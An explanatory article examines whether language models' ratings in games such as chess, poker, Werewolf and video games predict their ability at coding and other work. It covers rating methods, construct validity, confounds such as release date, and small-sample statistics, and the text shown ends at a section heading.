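# Whether game and contest ratings predict AI capability outside the game

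## What a game rating for a language model is

A game rating is a number, estimated from wins, draws and losses, that predicts how often one player will beat another at a given game. Chess federations have rated people this way for more than half a century, and researchers and companies now rate large language models too. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous amounts of text and reply to text with text. This lets them answer questions, write software and play chess.

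IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Both programs were built to play games and could do nothing else. Language models are general-purpose, so when one beats another at a board game, the result may be evidence that the winner reasons better and will also write better code or get further through a long piece of computer work. How well game results predict these other abilities has to be tested.

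Much of the evidence comes from Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind opened in August 2025 with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions. The platform began with chess and added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. By November 2026 it covered ten games and 39 models, according to *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

### What the organisers say games measure

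The usual way to test a language model is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with an answer key. But the questions and answers get into the text on which later models train, and once every good model scores close to 100%, the test no longer separates them. Asking people to vote for the better of two answers avoids both problems, but the results then depend on the voters' tastes. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the launch of its game-based testing platform in August 2025, gave these problems as reasons for turning to games. In a game, the rules settle who won, there is no fixed answer key to memorise, and the test gets harder as the opponents get better. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the platform an "objective & evergreen benchmark" in a post that Chess.com carried in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025).

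Memory still plays some part in the games. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Game Arena* that the models all favoured one chess opening, the Sicilian Defence. They therefore ran a second contest from 20 different preset openings, and the order of the models hardly changed, so a memorised favourite opening is unlikely to explain the ranking.

The organisers also claim that games test abilities that matter outside the game. Google wrote in August 2025 that games give "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence", and compared planning under pressure in a game with the thinking needed for hard problems in science and business. When Game Arena expanded in February 2026, Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, made a separate claim for each game. Kelly described chess as a test of strategic reasoning, adaptation and long-term planning,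 and poker as a test of risk management, in which a player must quantify uncertainty, infer hidden cards and adjust to the opponent's style. Werewolf is a party game in which eight players talk and vote while two of them secretly work to eliminate the rest. Kelly presented it as a test of the "soft skills", such as communication, negotiation and coping with ambiguity, that an AI assistant needs to work with people in a company. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues go further and call the abilities that games demand directly applicable to financial strategy, supply-chain planning and disaster response.

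It follows more or less from the rules of poker that playing well takes a sense of risk. The further claim that a model which handles risk well at poker will also handle it well in a supply chain is a testable prediction that needs its own evidence, and neither of Google's announcements offered a measurement to support it.

### One move, from prompt to board

A language model cannot move pieces itself, so it plays through software called a harness. The harness gives the model the state of the game, reads the move from the reply, and determines what happens if the move is illegal or unreadable.

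In Game Arena's chess contest, the harness sends the model a short text every turn with the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (a one-line code that lists the board row by row), all the moves so far, and the colour the model is playing. The text also includes instructions to play the strongest move, reason step by step, and finish with "Final Answer" and a move in standard chess notation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a sample in which White has only a king on h3, and Black, to move, has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5. The code for the rook's row is "1p3r2", which means one empty square, a black pawn, three empty squares, a black rook and two empty squares.

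The model writes out its reasoning and should end with Rh5, which is checkmate. The harness accepts the move even if the model leaves off the sign for mate. If the model answers Rh4 instead, the move is illegal because a rook on f5 cannot reach h4 in one move. The harness then replies in a single line that the move was not legal and that the model should try again, without giving a reason or listing the legal moves. The model has three retries. After a fourth bad answer it loses the game, in this case from a position where it had mate in one. A loss caused by failing to give a valid move in the required form is an instruction-following loss.

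Other harnesses have more lenient rules, or at least different ones. In Game Arena's poker, a second illegal action in a row makes the harness check or fold for the model, which loses at most that hand. A Werewolf player whose replies stay unreadable forfeits the turn. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) lets the model request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. The model gets no record of earlier moves, and it loses after three failed attempts at a valid request or after ten exchanges without a move. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) prints the legal moves in every prompt. Results from the different chess set-ups are all called chess results, but a model that tends to lose track of the board will do much worse under Game Arena's chess rules than with a list of legal moves.

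### From results to a rating

Most game ratings use the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the higher-rated player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If the ratings are equal, d is 0 and P is 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction.

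One of the two common ways to calculate ratings is to update them after each game, as chess clubs do. The new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings move. With K at 20, a player who leads by 100 points gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a loss. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) rated 20 language models this way at five board games in *Who is a Better Player*. The result depends somewhat on the order of the games, so they ran every tournament three times with a shuffled schedule and averaged the results.

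People improve with practice, so their ratings need updating from game to game, but a given version of a language model doesn't change, so all the results can be fitted at once. Game Arena does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each player a single strength γ and sets the probability that player i beats player j at γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). Taking 400 × log₁₀ γ converts the strengths to Elo ratings and gives the formula above. The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded results most probable, and they make each player's predicted total score equal its actual total score.

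Suppose player A beats B in 30 games out of 40, and B beats C in 30 out of 40. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 191 points, so A should be rated 382 points above C and beat C nine times in ten, even if the two have never played. If they then play 40 games and A wins only 24, no set of three ratings can reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A at 172, B at 86 and C at 0, which understates A's record against B (62% predicted, 75% actual) and overstates A's record against C (73% predicted, 60% actual).

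In the extreme case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a single strength per player cannot represent those results. Zhou and colleagues found an average of about 93 such loops in Gomoku (five in a row) and 8 in chess, where most games were drawn. But each pair of models played each game only three times, and luck alone will produce loops from so few games. Small samples also seemed to produce loops in Game Arena's Werewolf data, where Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found none among eight models over 31,472 games, but an average of about two in samples of 1,000 games drawn from the same records.

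Because luck affects game results, careful leaderboards give an interval with each rating. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws games at random from the record, with repeats allowed, and refits the ratings. Repeating this several hundred times shows how much the ratings vary. In chess results published by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues in 2026, OpenAI's model o3 played 400 games, 40 against each of ten other models. Its rating was 1009, with a 95% interval from 928 to 1107.

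### Relative and anchored ratings

A rating of 1009 means very little on its own, because only differences between ratings count. Somebody has to choose the zero point, and Game Arena's chess table gives 0 to the weakest model in the pool. Such a rating is relative because it places a model among the others that took part. An anchored rating ties the scale to something outside the pool, either programs of fixed strength or human players.

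The numbers for o3 at chess show how much hangs on this.

| Where the rating appears | What fixes the scale | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle's list of August 2025 | Estimate on a human scale | 1686 |
| Kolasani and colleagues | Chess engine matched to Chess.com players | 758 |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 = 0 | 1009 |
| Plomecka and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 = 0 | 931 |

The two figures for o3, 1009 and 931, differ partly because the zero point moved. The gap between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also grew. Sonnet was rated 189 in the earlier pool, 820 points below o3, and is 931 points below it in the later one. Ratings near the bottom of both pools have wide uncertainty intervals, and the set of opponents changed, so the extra 111 points may reflect that change, noise, or both. Plomecka and colleagues state that their ratings hold only for the models, games and matches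 that went into them.

The human-scale ratings for o3 are even further apart. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reports Kaggle's rating of 1686, while *LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani and colleagues, gives 758. They played o3 against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest setting corresponds to about 250 on Chess.com, and each further setting adds 125. They then solved for the rating at which o3's expected total score matched its actual score. Taken literally, the two ratings imply that the o3 on Kaggle's list would score more than 99% against the o3 in *LLM CHESS*. The gap is partly explained by the *LLM CHESS* test running o3 at low reasoning effort and with a different harness, but ratings described as "on the human scale" evidently don't all use the same scale. More recent models play much better. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, by chessbenchllm,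 anchors its list to engines with known ratings on the chess site Lichess. It puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, though from only 13 games at the setting rated and with an interval of about 400 points.

*BotzoneBench* rates language models only against programs, without a human scale. Li and colleagues built a ladder of bots for each of eight games, choosing from more than 200,000 that people have entered on Botzone, an online platform. Level 0 plays random legal moves. The bots at each higher level typically beat those one level down in 70% to 90% of games. A language model starts at the bottom, plays 32 games against each bot (64 in card games), taking each seat equally often, and moves up if it wins at least half of the decided games. Its score is the level it fails to pass plus its progress there, defined as twice its win rate. A model that wins 34% against Level 1 scores "Level 1,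 68%". A new model can be added without playing the other models or changing their scores, so one can compare models tested a year apart.

A ladder of bots measures skill well only near the levels at which its bots play. In chess the gaps between levels were large, and four of the five leading models Li and colleagues tested got stuck at Level 1 without a win, so their results give almost no indication of which of them plays best. The Hold'em poker ladder had too few strong bots. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat its top level, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never got past Level 1. But in Game Arena's poker, where the models played each other, GPT-5.2 came first of ten and Gemini 3 Pro Preview came eighth, losing money. The two contests differed in opponents, prompts and scoring (matches won on Botzone, chips won in Game Arena), and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Anchoring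 keeps a rating stable over time, but it does not make the rating a measure of general poker skill, let alone of anything beyond poker.

### Setting a rating beside an outside benchmark

Testing the organisers' prediction requires an outside benchmark, a test of something other than the game, such as coding, mathematics or multi-step computer work. The same models play the game and take the benchmark, and a correlation coefficient measures how well the two sets of results agree, from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

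Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. For each model, take its distance from the average on the game and its distance from the average on the benchmark, and multiply the two. Add up the products, then divide by a term that cancels the units:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Pearson correlation reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's rank correlation first replaces each score with its rank, so it measures only how closely the two tests agree on the order of the models. The example below uses five invented models.

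| Model | Chess rating | Coding score | Chess rank | Coding rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1400 | 71% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1100 | 78% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 900 | 52% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 600 | 55% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 200 | 30% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of models. With S = 4 and n = 5, the coefficient is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Pearson's correlation for the same scores is higher, at 0.89, because the swapped neighbours have similar coding scores and E is far behind on both tests.

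A correlation coefficient of 0.8 is weak evidence when it is based on only five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and eight of those would correlate with the chess ranking at 0.8 or higher. If chess and coding performance were unrelated, a coefficient at least this high would still occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

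## What a game rating measures, and what would make it a measure of general skill

A correlation between chess ratings and coding scores could be useful even if nobody knew what caused it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the example of an employer who tests workers by having them manipulate blocks. The employer doesn't care about blocks, but the score may predict something that matters on the job. A score's predictive validity is how well it predicts such an outcome. Often people want to know about a trait or ability that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety in a person or strategic reasoning in a language model. Cronbach and Meehl called this a construct, and construct validity is the extent to which a test's scores reflect it.

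Three claims about a chess rating are easily confused: that it measures skill at chess, that it reflects a wider ability such as planning, and that it predicts useful work such as repairing software. The claim about chess needs the least evidence, because the games are a sample of the skill. Given enough games against a fair range of opponents, the rating will be about right for chess under that harness. The claim about planning requires comparing the rating with results from other tests of planning.

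Showing that a game rating predicts performance at software work requires results from software work. The rating could predict that performance even if it doesn't measure planning, perhaps because the companies with the largest budgets produce the models that are best at both games and software. A rating could also measure planning very well and still predict performance in a particular job poorly, if that job depends mostly on knowing the employer's systems.

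Like games, many language-model benchmarks lack this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced such benchmarks. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What goes into a win

A win has several possible causes, and only some of them should help a model with anything else.

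A model has to produce valid moves before it can play well, so its rating can partly reflect how well it follows a format. That skill should carry over to work in which other software reads the model's output, but it has little to do with strategy. The problem is also common outside games. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required output in a specific format, which can add difficulty unrelated to the skill being tested. They recommend testing format skills separately and allowing retries. Game Arena's chess contest already allows retries, and an organiser who also kept a separate count of losses caused by failures to follow instructions would have most of what is needed to distinguish format skill from strategy.

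The organisers call chess a test of planning because choosing good moves requires a player to work out the likely replies, compare the resulting positions, and change plan when the opponent does something unexpected. This skill should carry over to other tasks in which early decisions constrain later ones. But a low rating need not mean poor planning. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people go wrong. If students often misread the questions in a mathematics test, for example, a low score no longer means weak mathematics. Similarly, a model that loses its queen because it has lost track of a bishop has trouble remembering the position, which is a different weakness from bad strategy. That weakness could still matter a good deal in long computer tasks.

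Knowledge of one game, such as chess openings or standard endgames, should help with almost nothing else. Cronbach and Meehl borrowed the point that a test is still a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but a poor one if coaching raises only the score. Likewise, if a company trained a model on millions of chess positions and only its chess improved, its rating would no longer be evidence of general skill.

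Models also differ in how much reasoning they write out before each move, usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Plomecka and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal ratings across ten games, Claude Opus 5 at 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 243. Opus 5 beat Sol at the board games other than chess, using 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn. Sol won at poker, 118 to 82, and at bargaining, using a little over twice as many tokens as Opus 5. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning won the games, since a model may also reason for longer in games that suit it. But an advantage that comes from longer reasoning will carry over only to tasks where someone pays for the model to reason as much.

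Some wins depend on the opponent. An aggressive poker player does well in a pool of models that fold too often and badly in a pool that calls. Noticing an opponent's habits and adapting to them should be useful in negotiation, but a fixed style that happens to suit the current pool should not be useful anywhere else. A contest can also draw on separate abilities. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), models set questions for each other and answered them, and the rank correlation between the two skills was only 0.69.

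Finally, some models are less willing than others to compete or deceive. Some players in Werewolf have to lie to win, so a model trained to be honest may lose even if it could lie convincingly. In a bargaining game, a model inclined to split things evenly may collect less than a ruthless one. Results like these reflect both a model's ability and its disposition. Any advantage that comes from disposition should carry over only to work that rewards the same behaviour, and an employer choosing an assistant might well prefer the more honest or fair-minded model, even if it lost the game.

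### The argument over games as general tests

Those who favour games point out that a test made up of separate questions leaves out much of what makes work difficult. Plomecka and colleagues stress that a player has to make a series of decisions, respond to others, cope with missing information and recover from earlier mistakes. To try to establish which abilities each game requires, they had fifteen AI researchers, all specialists in games or keen players, score the games from 0 to 5 on six demands: search and planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, uncertainty, social reasoning and language. The raters agreed fairly well, at 0.745 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An organiser can use scores like these to choose games that together cover a wide range of abilities.

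The flexibility of language models strengthens the case for treating game ratings as a measure of general skill. Unlike Deep Blue, which was built for chess, a general-purpose model with no special training in a game has only its general abilities to rely on, and it would seem to need them to play an unfamiliar game well.

Most games also avoid a scoring problem because they don't need a language model as a grader. Many benchmarks use one to grade free-form answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks graded this way tended to rank models alike even when they were supposed to test different things.

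The case against starts from the same expert ratings, which are researchers' judgments of what a game demands of a competent player. A language model may meet those demands differently. A person has to plan to play chess well, but a model may be able to play well by using patterns from the enormous number of recorded games in its training text. Plomecka and colleagues publish a skill profile for each model, but they calculate it from game results and the expert ratings, with no outside test, so it can't settle whether the model is planning or using such patterns.

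Games also have fixed rules, a known goal and a clear result, which most work lacks to some degree. An engineer or a manager, for example, often has to work out what the goal should be. A public leaderboard also gives companies a reason to train for the games on it, which would weaken any connection the ratings initially had with general ability.

Some evidence suggests that chess skill can be separate from general capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combined many benchmarks into one scale of general capability and checked it against the individual questions in five of them. The median rank correlation was 0.728, but for chess puzzles it was 0.098. The low correlation might mean that solving chess puzzles is a separate skill, or only that the puzzle scores are noisy. Solving puzzles also differs from playing whole games against an opponent.

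Both sides can accept that games call for planning. They disagree about whether a model that plays well must have used methods it could also use elsewhere. The answer may well vary from game to game. Chess has centuries of published games, so memory and game-specific training are serious alternative explanations for a high rating. They are weaker explanations for Dark Hex, one of Game Arena's ten games, in which players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. Few people play it, so a model would have had little to memorise.

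### Agreement with the right tests

If a chess rating reflects planning, it should correlate with other tests of planning and correlate less with tests of other things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. People tend to forget the discriminant one. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, and with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These results gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate ability. The claim that Werewolf tests soft skills needs the same check.

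Campbell and Fiske also warned that every score depends partly on the ability being measured and partly on the method of measuring it. In one of their examples, a researcher measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals by their activity in a wheel and with an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as highly as two measurements of the same drive in the wheel. But hunger in the wheel and hunger in the box correlated at only 0.48, so the apparatus affected the scores more than the drive did. In a game contest, the apparatus is the harness, which includes the prompts and the rules for illegal moves. Two games on the same platform may rank models alike because they share those prompts and rules.

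To separate ability from method, a researcher has to measure at least two abilities in at least two ways. For example, they could measure planning with chess and a written test, and social reasoning with Werewolf and another written test. If chess ratings measure planning, they should agree more closely with the written planning test than with either the written social test or Werewolf ratings, even though chess and Werewolf are both games.

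Ordinary benchmarks often fail such checks. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other, perhaps because a single general factor drives most scores. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. So a chess rating that agrees with a reasoning benchmark will probably agree with a general-knowledge quiz too. The agreement would then be evidence of broad capability, but it wouldn't support the narrower claim about strategic reasoning.

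Agreement in rank also doesn't show how large the gaps between models are. *The Price of Intelligence* used its capability scale to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling. When it left out six of the ten benchmarks that tied the scale together, the order of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998). But the gaps between models changed, and one estimate of the price decline went from about 59% a year to about 32%. So even if models ranked the same at chess and coding, a 200-point lead at chess would not correspond to any particular lead at coding.

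### Newer models do better at nearly everything

Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because both increase with age. Two measures of language models can likewise correlate because both increase with release date. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between general capability and release date across 757 models, and concedes that "almost any competent capability measure would pass" such a check.

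Suppose chess skill and coding skill each correlate with release date at 0.88 and have no other connection. Across models of all ages they will still correlate with each other at 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77. The partial correlation removes this effect:

r′ = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where r is the correlation between the game and the benchmark, and a and b are their correlations with release date. If a study found a correlation of 0.85 between chess and coding and both correlated with date at 0.88, the partial correlation would be 0.34.

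Model size can also make scores on different tasks correlate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict.

These adjustments can also remove too much. If newer models play better chess and write better code because they reason better, then release date is partly a stand-in for reasoning, and controlling for it removes some of the connection the researcher was looking for. Zhu (2026) makes this point in *One Capability or Many?* and suggests comparing models released around the same time, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between anyway.

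A more practical test is whether adding a game rating improves a prediction made without it. Zhu used data on 96 model configurations scored on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Release timing and scale alone accounted for about 46% of the variation in scores on those four. The average score on the eleven benchmarks other than the one being predicted accounted for 77%, a correlation of about 0.88.

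That is a high bar for a game. The average benchmark score correlates at 0.88 with the professional work. If a chess rating correlated at 0.8 with the average score, that link alone would imply a correlation of about 0.70 (0.8 × 0.88) between the rating and the work. A chess rating that correlated at 0.7 with the work would therefore add almost nothing to a prediction based on the average score. It could still be useful where nobody has run the other benchmarks, or where their questions have leaked into training data.

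### Close rivals and noisy scores

Shared growth makes unrelated skills look connected. Two other statistical effects work in the opposite direction and can hide a real connection.

Range restriction is the fall in a correlation when a study compares only models of similar strength. Height predicts success at basketball rather well in the whole population and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If a correlation of r holds across a full range of models, and a study then picks a group whose game ratings have only a fraction u of the original spread, the expected correlation in that group is

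r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter along it. The effect can be severe. Game Arena's overall ratings run from 78 to 424, but eleven of the 39 models lie between 177 and 211, a range in which the highest-rated model would be expected to score only 55% against the lowest. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 83 points for all 39 models and 13 for these eleven, so u is about 0.15. A true correlation of 0.8 between game ratings and coding across the full list would shrink to about 0.2 within this group. A researcher who tested only those models might conclude that games and coding are unrelated. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found a similar pattern without games. Small subsets of a benchmark agreed with the full benchmark more often about models that were far apart in performance.

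Noise also shrinks correlations. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models and not luck, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the benchmark).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.9, the expected observed correlation is about 0.635. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but only if they have trustworthy reliability figures. Bootstrap intervals alone don't provide those figures, because they reflect only chance variation in the games played. Changing the harness, prompt or set of opponents could shift the ratings much more.

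When the sample is small, a measured correlation can also be too high or too low by chance. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) repeats advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true value is near zero. Two unrelated skills could easily show a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3. For the eleven closely matched models in Game Arena, the standard error would be about 0.32, larger than the correlation of 0.2 that the study would be meant to detect.

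Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every model were independent. Models from one company often share training data and methods, and several may be versions of the same system. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models when calculating their intervals. All 39 models in Game Arena's overall ranking come from four companies.

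## Published correlations between game scores and other benchmarks

In five studies from 2024 to 2026, researchers compared game scores with outside benchmarks, using 5 to 17 models at a time. Most of the correlations are positive, and a few exceed 0.9.

### Chess and competitive programming

Kolasani and colleagues compared their chess ratings with scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems scored by the share a model solves at the first attempt. They included every entrant that had played their adjustable chess engine and appeared on LiveCodeBench's leaderboard. The Pearson correlation was 0.686 (p = 0.0888), meaning that a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about 9% of the time if chess and programming were unrelated.

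Those two figures reveal how many entrants there were. The significance test converts r into

t = r√((n − 2) / (1 − r²)),

and the p-value depends on t and n. Six entrants would give a p-value of 0.13, seven give 0.089 and eight would give 0.06, so there were seven.

Judging how strong the relation might be requires a confidence interval, because a p-value gives little information about strength. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which here is 0.840. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.5 for seven entrants, so the 95% interval for z is 0.840 ± 0.98, or −0.140 to 1.820. Converting both ends back to correlations gives −0.14 to 0.95, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight negative relation to a nearly perfect positive one. With 50 entrants, the same coefficient would have an interval from 0.50 to 0.81.

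Even the interval from −0.14 to 0.95 is too narrow, because only four models played the engine. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3-mini each entered at three levels of reasoning effort, and o3 and Grok 3 Mini at one level each. At least five of the seven points therefore come from two models, and some of the correlation presumably arises because a model does better at both chess and programming when it reasons for longer. Four independent models with the same coefficient would give an interval from −0.81 to 0.99.

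o3 at low reasoning effort had the highest chess rating, 758, but that rating fits its results poorly. A player rated 758 and always playing Black should score about 94% against the engine's weakest level and 46% against its fifth. o3 scored 82% and 72%, a much smaller gap, and then 3% against the tenth level. Kolasani and colleagues counted a game as lost if the model took too long to reply. Such losses would narrow the gap because they happen whatever the opponent's strength.

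The paper also compares the best model's chess rating of 758 with models' results in mathematics and programming. The average Chess.com player is rated 611, so the best model was a little better than a typical online player. OpenAI's o1, slightly older than o3, had scored 74% on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, and had reached the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. If anything, these rankings understate the gap between programming and chess, because people who enter programming contests are a more select group than people with a Chess.com account.

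In 2025, nobody could have worked out how well a model programmed from how well it played chess. The models could still have ranked in the same order on both, even if they were all poor at chess. Newer models play much better chess.

### Six video games and twenty benchmarks

In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which abilities each of six games draws on: Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros., Sokoban and Ace Attorney. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Ace Attorney is a courtroom drama in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony. The models play alone for points, so their scores are not game ratings and don't measure skill in dealing with an opponent.

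Hu, Huo and colleagues collected rankings of eight models on 20 outside benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation of each benchmark with each game. They left out Super Mario because its scores varied too much between runs. An earlier version of the paper, *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), contains the game scores and benchmark rankings, but the column headings in the ranking table seem to be in the wrong order and need correcting before the coefficients can be recalculated. As printed, they would put o3 last on ten of the 20 benchmarks and Llama 4 Maverick first on nine. Reordering the headings gives sensible rankings and reproduces the patterns the researchers describe.

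On those figures, Sokoban correlates at 0.95 with Aider, a code-editing test, and at 0.90 with AIME mathematics problems. Tetris and 2048 correlate most strongly with EnigmaEval, a collection of difficult puzzles, at 0.95 and 0.90 respectively. Candy Crush correlates at 0.86 with Aider. Ace Attorney correlates at 0.98 with the language section of LiveBench, a benchmark covering several subjects.

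With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Five games and 20 benchmarks make 100 pairs, so about five pairs would reach that level by chance if the games and benchmarks were unrelated. More than half of the pairs reach it, so the games and benchmarks very likely have something in common.

Showing that a particular game correlates with a particular skill is much harder. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each pair has to reach the 0.05% level, which for eight models without ties requires a correlation of about 0.98. Only the pair of Ace Attorney and LiveBench's language section reaches that level. They rank the models in the same order, except that the game has three ties.

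The link between Sokoban and mathematics or coding looks less specific on inspection. Sokoban's highest correlation, 0.97, is with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that require extensive academic knowledge. Its correlations with the three coding benchmarks are 0.95, 0.63 and −0.28. LiveBench's mathematics section ranks the eight models in the same order as two tests of image understanding, so any game's ranking must match all three equally well. These results fail the discriminant check that Campbell and Fiske called for.

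The difference between reasoning models and other models is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Five of the eight models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The other three took the bottom three places in all five games and in most of the benchmarks. If two tests both ranked the reasoning models above the other three but ordered the models within each group at random, their rankings would still correlate at 0.71 on average. The correlation between Tetris and AIME falls from 0.74 across all eight models to 0.30 among the five reasoning models, though five models are too few to estimate it precisely.

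### Breaking a game into abilities

Hu, Huo and colleagues went on to two more elaborate methods. Low-rank factorisation begins with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. It assumes that a few hidden abilities produce all the scores:

score of model m on test t ≈ Σₖ aₘₖ bₖₜ,

where aₘₖ is how much of ability k the model has, and bₖₜ is how heavily the test depends on it. If a model has 0.9 of one ability and 0.3 of another, and a test weights each at 0.5, the predicted score is 0.6. A computer adjusts all the a's and b's until the predictions come as close as possible to the real table. It doesn't know what the abilities are. The researchers name each one after the tests that depend on it most.

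The analysis found four abilities. The first correlated with benchmarks of language and general knowledge, the second with coding, the third with puzzles and symbols, and the fourth with physics. Ace Attorney scores depended mostly on the language and knowledge ability, Tetris and 2048 on the puzzle ability, Candy Crush on coding and puzzles, and Sokoban on puzzles and physics.

Sokoban's result doesn't quite agree with the correlations, which grouped it with mathematics and coding. That isn't surprising, because different sets of hidden abilities can fit the same table equally well, as Hu, Huo and colleagues acknowledge. The method also has a lot of freedom here, because with four abilities it fits 132 numbers to a table of 200 cells (eight models by 25 tests).

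The other method, linear regression, predicts a model's rank at a game from its ranks on five kinds of benchmark:

predicted game rank = w₀ + w₁ × language + w₂ × physics + w₃ × vision + w₄ × mathematics + w₅ × coding.

The weights minimize the squared errors, and none may be negative, since being worse at mathematics should not make a model better at Tetris. A large weight suggests that the game relies on that skill. In Sokoban and Tetris, coding and mathematics had the largest weights, about 2 each. In Ace Attorney, language had 3.4 and mathematics 2.4, and in Candy Crush, physics had 3.4 and coding 2.5. For these four games, the correlations between predicted and actual ranks were between 0.83 and 0.93. For 2048 and Super Mario, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.30, so the weights for those games explain very little. In their conference slides, *Lmgame Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues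 nonetheless list 2048 with mathematics and coding, and Super Mario with physics.

The good fits are weaker evidence than they look, because each equation has six fitted numbers and only eight models to fit. The researchers also did not test the equations on models left out of the fitting. An ordinary regression with five predictors, fitted to eight points of random noise, explains five-sevenths of the variation on average, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85. Ruling out negative weights lowers that somewhat.

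The weights also depend on which skills are included in the equation. *LMGAME-BENCH* fitted it again with general knowledge and puzzle-solving in place of language and physics. Tetris's weight for puzzle-solving was 6.6, its weight for mathematics fell from 2.0 to almost nothing, and the fit improved to 0.94. Ace Attorney now also seemed to depend most on puzzle-solving. The method cannot determine which set of weights is right, because there are eight models and they rank in mostly the same order on every skill.

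The Ace Attorney result is harder to interpret because the models may have memorized the script. Fans have put transcripts of the game online, and the researchers asked eleven models to write out parts of two cases. Models whose versions were closer to the real script also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers then changed the names, paraphrased the text and told the models to reason from the evidence. In a test of six models, the correlation fell to 0.62 and was not significant. But with only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be significant, so the changes may have reduced the role of memory without removing it.

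### Games played in conversation

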